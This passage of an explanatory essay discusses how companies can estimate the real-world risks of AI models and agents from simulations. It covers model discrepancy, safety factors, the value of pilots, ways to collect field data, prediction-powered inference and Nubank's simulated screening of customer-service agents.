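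z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation made under conditions x, η(x, θ) is the output of the simulation under those conditions with settings θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy, and ε is measurement noise. Averaging many observations made under the same conditions cancels out the noise but not the discrepancy, because each one contains the same δ(x).

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) used an imaginary machine that turns effort into work to show what happens when analysts leave δ out. In the simulation, work equals effort multiplied by the machine's efficiency, whose true value is 0.65. The real machine loses a growing share of the effort to friction, so an effort of x produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the simulation gives 2.6 units of work even with the correct efficiency, while the real machine produces about 2.2.

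In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk about this work, O'Hagan (2015) showed what analysts would conclude from fitting the frictionless simulation to noisy observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

| Observations | Estimated efficiency | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
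| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

With more data, the analysts become more certain of a wrong value. The error also grows outside the range of the data. At an effort of 20, the fitted simulation predicts 11.3 units of work, but the machine produces 6.5.

Adding δ to the analysis solves only part of the problem. When Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan modeled the discrepancy as a flexible curve, their predictions within the range of the data became accurate, but the estimated efficiency was still wrong, because for any efficiency, some discrepancy makes the total fit the data perfectly. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) proposes a way to separate efficiency from discrepancy, but it works only if the average discrepancy is fixed in advance. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only by adding realistic knowledge about friction, such as that friction losses are zero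 at zero effort and increase with effort.

The error bars on a simulated result normally measure only sampling error, so running the simulation more times narrows them even if the simulation does not resemble real use. Suppose a company replays a million conversations with its chat model and finds 100 dangerous replies. The usual 95% range for the rate is about 81 to 122 per million. If the company replays 100 million conversations and finds the same rate, the range narrows to about 98 to 102. But suppose the replay has no live search tool, and searching would have led to another 200 dangerous replies per million. The real rate is then 300 per million, and neither range includes it.

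Analysts can sometimes detect a discrepancy by fitting the simulation to different parts of the data, because a wrong simulation may give incompatible estimates (*An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models*, 2023). With unlimited data, efforts between 0.1 and 2 give the machine an efficiency of 0.605, while efforts between 2 and 6 give 0.529. The simulation treats efficiency as a constant, so the different estimates show that it is missing something. With only 11 observations in each range, however, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, which agree within their error bars, so analysts would not notice the problem.

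### Swapping the simulator

If two equally plausible simulators lead to different decisions, the company can't rely on either one to decide. Testers can check for this by running the same assessment with both. Suppose the company will accept up to five injuries a month. Forecasts of two and four both support a release, although one is twice the other, but forecasts of two and 40 support opposite decisions. This is a realistic concern, since changing the simulated customer moved one agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points in a study by Seshadri and colleagues.

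An easier check is to reword the agent's instructions without changing their meaning. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run several AI agents together, recommends this. If the results change substantially, they depend on details that the tester chose more or less arbitrarily.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than disagreement. Two language models that learned from similar text may both play customers who are too patient, and so give the same wrong answer. Disagreement can also mislead if one simulator is bad, so testers should compare each simulator with any field data they have before treating the two as equally plausible.

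### Numbers nobody has measured

A simulation's forecast may depend mostly on a guess. Varying the unmeasured inputs can reveal this, but the people who make the guess often also choose its plausible range. If that range is too narrow, an important guess can appear to have little effect on the forecast.

This check also misses guesses that are hidden in the structure of the model. Suppose an agent makes a wrong payment only if an automatic check and a human reviewer both miss the error. The check misses 10% of errors and the reviewer misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 2%, but this assumes that the two miss errors independently. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to release an AI system, recommends using these bounds until someone has demonstrated independence:

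max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability that both fail ≤ min(p, q)

If p = 10% and q = 20%, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 10%, so it could be as much as five times the 2% estimate. Varying p and q one at a time would not reveal this, because the model has no parameter for how often the two fail together.

### Differences between the test and the release

A simulation gives little information about inputs, tools or users it does not include. Reid and colleagues point out that a tester who adds a tool or rewords a prompt is in effect testing a different agent. The basic check is to compare lists of what the test included and what the release will include.

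Srivastava suggests recording, with every test result, the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources, and how heavily the result depends on each. If a result depends critically on the model, a minor update to the model means repeating the test, and a major update makes the result invalid. The result of testing a spending limit enforced by a separate server might not depend on the model at all, in which case it could still be used after the model changes.

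The size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built a small computer-controlled wind tunnel and trained a neural network to estimate a hatch's position from air-pressure readings. Changing one barometer setting made the network fail. The list can also miss changes in how people use an unchanged system. Srivastava acknowledges that the rules do not yet cover a series of tiny updates that add up to a large one.

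### Failures that keep appearing and failures that cannot

Testers can shuffle their test conversations, divide them into batches, and count the new kinds of failure in each. If four batches of 10,000 conversations add 12, 7, 6 and 5 new kinds, the next batch will probably add several more, and real use will add others. Testers can use the Good–Turing estimate to calculate the rate at which new kinds should appear. If the batches add 12, 2, 0 and 0, the testers have probably seen most of the kinds that this simulation readily produces.

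The number of kinds of mistake depends on how broadly the testers define each kind, as does the number of kinds of conversation. It also keeps rising if a grader gives the same mistake several labels, and levels off if a program writes all the questions and repeats the same few ideas.

Some failures cannot appear in a simulation, however large the sample is. For example, no email can bounce if the imitation mail server accepts every message. To look for such gaps, testers can list the steps that would lead to a particular harm and check whether the simulation can produce each one. They can then cause the failure deliberately and see whether the grader detects it.

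Reid and colleagues list several common simplifications that can remove a necessary step. These include testing each agent alone, limiting the available tools, supplying only neatly structured information and stopping after a short time. For example, if ten purchasing agents use the same language model, they may all misread the same unusual invoice, causing the company to pay it ten times. A test of one agent would show at most one wrong payment.

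Planting a failure shows that the simulation can register it, but does not help estimate the real rate, because the testers decided how often it would happen. Testers also cannot plant failures they have not thought of.

### No record of forecasts

A simulation can pass all these checks without anyone having compared its forecasts with reality. The company should ask whether anyone recorded a forecast before the outcome was known, how large the error was, and whether a simple forecast, such as last month's rate, would have been more accurate. A good fit to data that the modellers used to adjust the simulation does not count as such a comparison. Few safety tests have a record of this kind, so OpenAI's scored forecasts for GPT-5.4 are valuable despite their errors.

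A simulation that has matched past data well can still be wrong about a different kind of question. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Analysts fit a slightly wrong simulation to 91 temperature readings from the first unit of time. The fitted curve stays within about 4% of the true temperature during that period, but it predicts a maximum of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, when the true maximum is 12.2. Fitting the simulation to readings up to time 4, well after the peak, brings the estimate to 11.9.

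Forecasts that are accurate within the range of past data may fail beyond it. If a company has correctly forecast how often its model invents facts in ordinary conversations, that is some reason to trust its next forecast of invented facts. It is much less reason to trust a forecast of injuries, or of what the model will do once it can send emails.

### How much evidence a decision needs

Every simulation shows some of these signs, so the company also needs to know how much doubt it can accept. Under engineering standards, this depends on the decision. Under ASME V&V 40, a 2018 American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for medical devices, a team first states the question the model should help answer and the model's exact role in answering it (the "context of use"). The team then rates how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences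 of a wrong decision would be. The higher the ratings, the more evidence the team needs that the model is credible.

A team might use a simulation to choose which of five hip implant designs to test in the laboratory. A mistake would waste some time, so the simulation needs little supporting evidence. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, a mistake could injure patients, and the team would need to compare the simulation's results with physical measurements under similar loads. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration in November 2023 follows the same approach for companies that seek approval for a device. NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, also takes into account both the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of the decision.

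This principle also applies to AI. A company needs less evidence to choose which of two chat models to test further than to release one without any field data. But the rest of the method is hard to apply to open-ended systems. The context of use for an implant can specify one quantity, such as the greatest stress in the metal, and a range of body weights and movements. Engineers can then test real implants across that range, and the laws of mechanics give them good reason to trust the simulation between the tested points. A general chat model has no comparable list of conditions, and no such laws to justify trusting a simulation in conditions that haven't been tested.

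The scope of existing guidance reflects this difficulty. The FDA document covers models built from physical or biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models. According to Srivastava, the April 2026 US interagency guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

A developer can make the older approach more useful by narrowing what the system can do. If an agent can only issue refunds, and a separate server rejects any refund above $100, engineers can specify the largest possible loss per refund and test the limit directly. They still cannot list everything customers might write, but as long as the server works, no message can cause a refund above $100.

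Srivastava's procedure tries to extend the principle to agents. When a possible harm is severe or irreversible, the evidence cannot come only from the team that built the system, and a safeguard counts only if someone has measured how well it works under difficult conditions. The harm keeps its severe rating even if safeguards exist, so a company cannot use an untested safeguard to justify weaker tests. These rules are sensible, but Srivastava says nobody has yet shown that the procedure leads to better decisions.

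### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues propose a simple correction for the difference between simulation and reality. They multiply a failure's rate in the simulation by a safety factor to estimate its rate in real use. They recommend a small factor for a well-tested simulation of a constrained setting and a larger one for a complex setting. With a factor of 10, a simulated rate of two failures per million conversations gives an estimate of 20 per million.

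Applying a safety factor of n to the simulated rate takes almost no effort and is better than treating the rate as exact, but n is hard to choose. Structural engineers can base their safety factors on how real materials break and how real structures have performed. For a new AI system, the corresponding evidence would be simulated rates paired with real ones, and the company is using a simulation because it lacks the real rates.

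*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes how engineers can correct the results of a fast, simplified model used in place of a slow, detailed one. They run both models on a set of examples and measure the average difference between the results and the spread of those differences. They then shift the fast model's results by the average and widen the uncertainty range to account for the spread. Smyl warns that a simple correction may be inadequate when the error varies strongly with the input.

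A safety factor of 2 would have left five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 too low. A factor of 21 would have been enough for the worst forecast, but it would also have raised a nearly perfect forecast of 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies to about 4,200. The company would have learned only after the release that it needed a factor of 21.

A safety factor also has no effect on a simulated rate of zero. The company can avoid this by multiplying the upper bound instead of the observed rate. After a million clean conversations, the rule of three gives a bound of three failures per million, and a factor of 10 raises it to 30. But if the simulation could not have produced the failure, neither figure is a valid bound on the rate in real use. Reid and colleagues themselves warn against treating an absence of failures as evidence that there are none. To find rare failures, they recommend deliberate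 attacks and disruptions over endless repetition of normal conditions.

### When no failure appears

A clean result should reassure the company more if the simulation was more likely to reveal a serious flaw. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has such a flaw, and the simulation never reports a flaw that isn't there. If the simulation would reveal a real flaw 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 9%. If it would reveal the flaw only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%, and if it could not reveal the flaw, the chance stays at 50%.

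Srivastava turns this into a decision rule. Before running the test, the company must choose the highest failure rate it will tolerate. The claim that the model stays within this limit is "supported" only if the test's upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the limit. The claim is "refuted" if the evidence shows that the model exceeds the limit. If the evidence is too weak to show either, the claim is "unresolved", and the company may not treat the model as safe. The record must give an upper bound on the remaining risk or state that nobody could estimate one.

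Suppose a company will tolerate one dangerous reply per million conversations. A million simulated conversations without a dangerous reply would not settle whether the model meets that limit, because the upper bound on the rate would be three per million. Three million would support the claim that it does, but only for the model version and kinds of use in the sample. If the simulation leaves out an important kind of use, even a billion conversations without a dangerous reply would not settle the question for that use.

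Applied strictly, this rule could block almost every release, since some severe harm will nearly always remain unresolved. It also doesn't account for what people lose when a useful system is withheld. Srivastava therefore allows a restricted release if a tested control outside the model keeps the unresolved harm from reaching people. Releasing the model to only 1% of users is not enough, because those users could still be harmed.

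A mail server that refuses to send anything outside the hospital could be the control for an agent that might email medical details to strangers. Dangerous medical advice has no comparably simple control, so under these rules the company would need better evidence before letting the model answer medical questions. Some of that evidence can come only from real people using the model.

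## When and how to collect real-world data instead

Collecting evidence from real people takes time and money and can hurt them, so the company needs to judge beforehand whether the evidence would be worth it.

### The value of a pilot

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. In 1966 Ronald Howard illustrated the idea with a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. He asked how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid. The most it should pay is its expected profit when it knows that bid, minus its expected profit when it has to guess.

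The company with the chat model can do the same calculation. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 10, in whatever unit the company uses to compare benefits with harms. It also causes harm of 2 with probability 0.8, or 60 with probability 0.2. The release is then worth

0.8 × (10 − 2) + 0.2 × (10 − 60) = 6.4 − 10 = −3.6

Holding back is worth 0, so the company should hold back.

Now suppose the company can first run a pilot, a small trial with real users, that correctly tells low harm from high harm 90% of the time. It will release the model only if the pilot points to low harm. With probability 0.72, the harm is low and the pilot is right, and the company gains 8. With probability 0.02, the harm is high and the pilot is wrong, and it loses 50. The plan is worth

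0.72 × 8 − 0.02 × 50 = 4.76

Without the pilot the company would get 0, so the pilot is worth 4.76 before its cost. A perfect pilot would be worth 6.4, which is the most the company should pay for any study of this question. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) treats this value of perfect information only as an upper limit and judges each pilot by what that pilot could reveal.

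Further simulation has no value to the company if it gives the same result whether harm is high or low, because the company would withhold the model with or without it. Even an informative study has no value if it can't change the decision. If the pilot were right only 60% of the time, a reassuring result would lower the chance of high harm from 20% to 14.3%. But releasing the model is worthwhile only if that chance is below 13.8%, so the company would withhold it whatever the pilot showed.

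This gives a rule: collect field data when the result could change the decision and simulation cannot separate the possibilities.

The data must also arrive while somebody can act on them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of a firm's deployed agent, argues that evaluation has value only when a repair depends on it. Findings arrived every two weeks for five months, but the firm changed the live agent only three times. This suggests that the firm lacked repairs rather than information, although the same pattern would appear if it had a policy of bundling many repairs into each change.

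### Probabilities nobody can defend

The 20% chance of high harm is invented, and for a real model experts might suggest anything from 5% to 50%. The company may not need to settle the disagreement.

| Chance of high harm | Best decision without a pilot | Value of the pilot before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0 |
| 5% | Release | 1.49 |
| 20% | Hold back | 4.76 |
| 50% | Hold back | 1.10 |
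| 70% | Hold back | 0 |

If the pilot costs 1, it is worth running for any probability between about 4% and 51%. Without a pilot, an expert who estimates 5% would release the model and one who estimates 50% would hold it back, but both should agree to run the pilot first.

The table still depends on an estimate of the pilot's accuracy and on the assumption that harm is either 2 or 60. A commenter on *value of information four examples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that such calculations usually assume a "small world", in which the model of the decision is complete and unbiased. The commenter adds that people cannot predict the results of research very well before they have done any. The calculation leaves out the chance that a pilot will reveal a kind of harm nobody had included, so it may undervalue the first pilot of a new kind of system.

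### Harm that a pilot could cause

The harm the pilot causes counts against running it. If the pilot covers 1% of use and harm is proportional to use, its expected harm is 1% of 13.6, or about 0.14, which is small compared with 4.76.

Some harms don't get smaller when a system has fewer users. An agent with ten users could publish a hospital's patient records, and nobody could make them private again. A company that publishes a model's weights for a trial cannot recall them either. Suppose that, if the harm is high, the pilot itself might cause all 60 units of it. The calculation would still favour the pilot if the chance of this was below roughly 40%. Since high harm has a probability of 20%, the company would be accepting up to an 8% chance that the pilot causes a catastrophe.

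Many people would refuse that gamble even if they agreed that its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. The information mainly benefits the company and its future users, while the harm falls on patients who never agreed to take part. The users' consent covers only the risks to themselves. If the harm is irreversible, what the company learns comes too late for the patients already harmed. On this argument, the company should not deliberately expose people to a severe danger they have not accepted just to measure it.

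The main objection to banning pilots is that withholding a useful model also harms people, including those who would have received good medical advice. A ban would be perverse if the company could then release the model to everyone without a pilot. But this objection is much weaker when the company can hold the model back or get the evidence another way.

In some cases nobody would consider running a real-world experiment. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of a government that wants to simulate an invasion. The simulation would need facts about troops, weapons and morale on both sides, and the government can't run "practice invasions" to test its assumptions.

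### Failures too rare for a pilot

A pilot can be just as uninformative as a simulation. Suppose high harm now means one catastrophe in 10 million conversations, and low harm means one in a billion. A pilot of 100,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing no catastrophe if harm is high and a 99.99% chance if harm is low. Finding no catastrophe lowers the probability of high harm from 20% to 19.8%, which would not change the decision.

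The company could look for more frequent events that come before the catastrophe. If an agent must write an email to the wrong person before it can leak medical details, testers can count the wrong addresses in unsent drafts. To estimate the leak rate from that count, they still have to estimate how often the later safeguards would fail.

### Smaller scope, delay and indirect evidence

When a pilot would be too dangerous or too small, the company can still reduce what the system is allowed to do. Srivastava treats each decision as a choice about using AI at a particular scope, which includes how many cases the system handles, what it can do without approval, and who it affects.

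The paper uses an invented example to show why scope matters. An agent makes payments, and 1% of its cases are unsafe. Each unsafe payment that gets through costs $200, and the company will tolerate an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Reviewers can check 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see.

| Cases per day | Expected yearly loss without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
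| 300 (pilot) | $219,000 | $32,850 |
| 1,644 (planned release) | $1,200,120 | $827,820 |

The pilot would stay within the limit even if the reviewers caught nothing, so its success would be no evidence that review is adequate for the planned release. At 1,644 cases a day, the reviewers see just over a third of them and the company far exceeds its limit, but it would stay within the limit at up to about 920 cases a day. Srivastava also argues that evidence about a system never applies to one with more authority. If people approve every refund that an agent suggests, their experience doesn't show that the agent could safely issue refunds alone.

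The company could also delay the release, and it is easy to overestimate how much value this would lose. Suppose the benefits and harms of the chat model would be spread evenly over two years. If the company waits three months for evidence as good as the pilot's, the value of that evidence falls from 4.76 to about 4.2. But waiting helps only if someone produces the evidence in the meantime, for instance because another company has released a similar model.

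Indirect evidence can come from people who were exposed without an experiment. Researchers learned that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing people who had chosen to smoke with people who had not, and working hard to rule out other differences between them. The company could likewise study harms from models that people already use. It could also have hospital staff use the agent on invented patient records, so that they could make real mistakes without leaking any patient's details. Or it could test one step towards a harm, as Hong and colleagues did with novices in a biology laboratory.

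Watching the real system in its real setting is more informative than any of this. If the remaining evidence cannot distinguish low harm from high harm, the company in the example should keep holding back.

### Five ways to collect field data

Where exposure is acceptable, the company can choose between several methods.

| Method | What it can reveal | Main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel running | Errors on current inputs | No one sees or reacts to the new replies |
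| Consenting trial | What people do with the replies | Volunteers, assigned tasks, short duration |
| Staged release | Outcomes for real users | Unusual early users; few rare or slow harms |
| Monitored logs | What users and the system wrote | Consequences happen outside the log |
| Incident reports | Harm in the world, including unexpected kinds | Under-reporting; unknown number of uses |

In silent parallel running, often called a shadow run, the new model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but users see only the old model's replies. A shadow run uses the same software as the live product, so it could avoid the problem that spoiled OpenAI's forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator. But each conversation continues from the old model's reply, so testers never see how users would have answered the new one. If the model is an agent, testers also have to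 block or imitate its actions. Srivastava concludes that a shadow run can show errors but not the system's benefits, since nobody uses its output.

In a trial with consenting participants, people do use the output, and testers can randomly assign some of them to a control group, as Bean and colleagues did in their study of medical advice. However, volunteers may be more careful or more comfortable with AI than other users, and they know somebody is watching. A trial that assigns tasks also cannot show which tasks people would have chosen themselves.

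A staged release gives the new model to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. If the company picks the first users at random and compares them with the rest, the differences show how the new model affects people who bring their own problems to it. If users have to sign up, the first ones are likely to be the most enthusiastic and experienced. Even if the new model handles 1% of 100 million monthly interactions, a dangerous reply that happens once in a million interactions could easily not appear in the first month. Emotional dependence might take longer than that to develop.

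Logs can cover all users and cost little to collect, but they record only the conversation. A satisfied user and one who gives up may both stop writing. Someone who follows bad advice and ends up in hospital may never mention it to the model. Users may also avoid being logged when they discuss something sensitive.

Incident reports can describe harms that happen outside the conversation and harms that nobody thought to monitor. But most incidents may go unreported. Thirty reports of injury would mean about 300 injuries if one in ten is reported, and about 3,000 if one in 100 is. A rise from 30 reports to 60 could mean that injuries doubled or that a newspaper article told people where to report them.

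A second source can help estimate how many injuries the company hasn't heard about. Suppose hospitals separately record 40 injuries that involve the chat model, and six of these are also among the company's 30 reports. The company has received reports of 15% of the hospitals' cases. If it hears about the same share of all injuries, there were about 30 ÷ 0.15, or 200, injuries in total. But the two sources are probably not independent. Severe injuries are more likely to appear in both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

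### When people respond to the system

Even unbiased field data can go out of date because people change their behaviour in response to the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift caused by releasing a predictive model. A prediction can cause or prevent the outcome it describes.

Suppose the company publishes a monthly forecast of injuries, and users take more care when the forecast is higher, so a forecast of f leads to 6 − 0.5f injuries. Before publishing any forecasts, the company counts six injuries a month, so its first forecast is six. Users become careful, and only three injuries occur. The company then forecasts three, users relax, and 4.5 occur. If it keeps using the latest count as its next forecast, the numbers settle at four, because a forecast of four leads to four injuries.

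*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such a forecast performatively stable. It matches the outcomes that follow when people act on it, while the original forecast of six matched only past outcomes. The paper also shows when repeated retraining will reach a stable point. Retraining reaches one here because each additional injury in the forecast prevents only half an injury. If each prevented two, the forecasts would swing further from the stable point every month.

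The theory also covers people who adapt on purpose. If the company's filter blocks the wording of last month's most common jailbreak, attackers will try other wordings, so replaying last month's conversations through the new filter would overestimate how many attacks it stops. A staged release would show some of this adaptation but perhaps not all, since attackers have less reason to study a filter that protects only 1% of users.

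Field data describe how people behaved with one version of the system at one level of use. The company needs new data after any change that gives people a reason to behave differently, even if the old data were accurate.

### Correcting a simulation with real cases

The company can use both a large simulation and a small set of field data. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads. Understanding AI points out that Waymo could use the real miles to check and improve its simulator.

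Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two kinds of data in an estimate. Their method uses many cases with only a prediction, and a smaller number with both a prediction and the true outcome. For an average, such as a failure rate, the calculation is

corrected rate = average prediction − average of (prediction − outcome) on the checked cases

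The idea is similar to a much older method in survey statistics. Here the predictions come from a simulation, with 1 meaning failure and 0 meaning no failure.

Suppose the company simulates a million conversations and finds a failure rate of 2.0%. It then checks 1,000 real conversations and compares each outcome with the simulation's prediction for it. The simulation correctly predicted 17 failures, missed 8 others, and predicted 3 that did not happen. It therefore predicted 20 failures when there were 25, which is 0.5 percentage points too low. Adding this to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 2.5%.

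The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 1,000 checked cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

corrected rate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the predictions ÷ N)

where n is the number of checked cases and N is the number of cases with only a prediction. In this example, the interval is 2.5% ± 0.65 points. Increasing the simulation from one million conversations to 100 million would barely narrow it, while checking 4,000 real conversations instead of 1,000 would halve it.

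The simulation still makes the estimate more precise. With the 1,000 real conversations alone, the estimate would be 2.5% ± 0.97 percentage points, and the company would need to check about 2,200 conversations to match the precision it got with the simulation. The benefit depends on whether the simulation fails in the same conversations as the real system. If its predictions had the same average but were otherwise unrelated to the outcomes, the simple formula above would give an interval of about ±1.3 percentage points, and the company would get a narrower interval by ignoring the simulation.

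A bad simulation makes the corrected estimate less precise but does not bias it, if two assumptions hold. First, at least in the basic version of the method, the checked cases and the simulated ones must come from the same distribution. If all the checked conversations come from patient, experienced volunteers, the measured error may be far smaller than the error for everyone else. Second, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses, the predictions must be independent of the checked data. If the company adjusted its simulator until it matched those 1,000 conversations, it would have to check new conversations.

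The method also needs pairs of simulated and real results. A replay can supply them, because testers can compare the replayed reply with the live reply to the same message. When a simulated user invents a new problem, there is no real outcome to compare with the simulated one.

The correction helps little when failures are very rare. If the simulation predicts one failure per million conversations and none of the 1,000 checked conversations fails, the measured error is close to zero. But by the rule of three, the simulation could still be missing up to three failures per 1,000 conversations, or 3,000 per million.

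### Screening agents at Nubank

Nubank, a digital bank, used simulation to decide which versions of its customer-service agents to test on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Developers first simulate conversations with the current agent. They state what a proposed change must improve and by how much, then simulate the changed agent under the same conditions. A version that meets the requirement goes to a live test in which some customers use it and others use the current agent.

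In the simulator, Snowglobe, language models play the customers and write the responses of the agent's tools. Two of the paper's authors work at Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

One test of the simulator compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four past versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. A language model graded every conversation on five possible failures, and the average of these grades gave each version a failure score.

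| Version | Failure score in simulation | Failure score in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.408 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.363 |
| 4 | 0.303 | 0.297 |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. The correlation between the scores was 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four versions, this is weak evidence, because two unrelated sets of four scores would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Still, Snowglobe did better than a simpler simulator built from two prompted language models, which ranked the best version last.

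The simulated customers also wrote too much, with a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers. Other studies found the same fault in simulated users, and it could hide an agent's trouble with short, vague requests.

Nubank then used the simulator to test four revisions of a new agent for a wider range of card problems. One revision reduced the rate of unnecessary transfers to human staff from 22.4% to 16.0%, while the other three raised it to between 28.8% and 34.0%. In a later live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old card-delivery agent (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). Customer satisfaction, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose by 36.7 points.

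For the next change, the team tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model they chose did better than the current one on some measures but much worse at looking up a card's status, failing 35.2% of the time compared with 2.4%. Because they found this problem in simulation, they could revise the model's instructions before the live test. In that test, the model raised the share of sessions completed without a human by a further 8.8 points (7.9 to 9.7), with no clear change in satisfaction.

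This is good evidence that simulation can help a company find improvements without trying every idea on customers, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from the simulation. The first live test compared two different agents, and there was no comparison with a version that developers had improved without the simulator. Alcobaça and colleagues also report no live results for the rejected versions, so it is unknown how many were better than the simulation suggested.

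Developers used simulation to look for large differences and left smaller or ambiguous ones to live tests, which fits the value-of-information rule. If a bad version did better in simulation, they could still reject it after a live test.

But the live tests measured service and satisfaction, which are only loosely related to harm. The satisfaction scores came from a survey, and customers who answer surveys may differ from the rest. In the first test, the survey sample was about 2,000, compared with 27,800 for the share of completed sessions. The simulation used imitation versions of every tool that could change a record, and Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test the bank's underlying systems, their delays or the lasting effects of the agent's actions. If a fault in those systems sent a new card to a customer's old address, running more simulated conversations would not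 reveal it.
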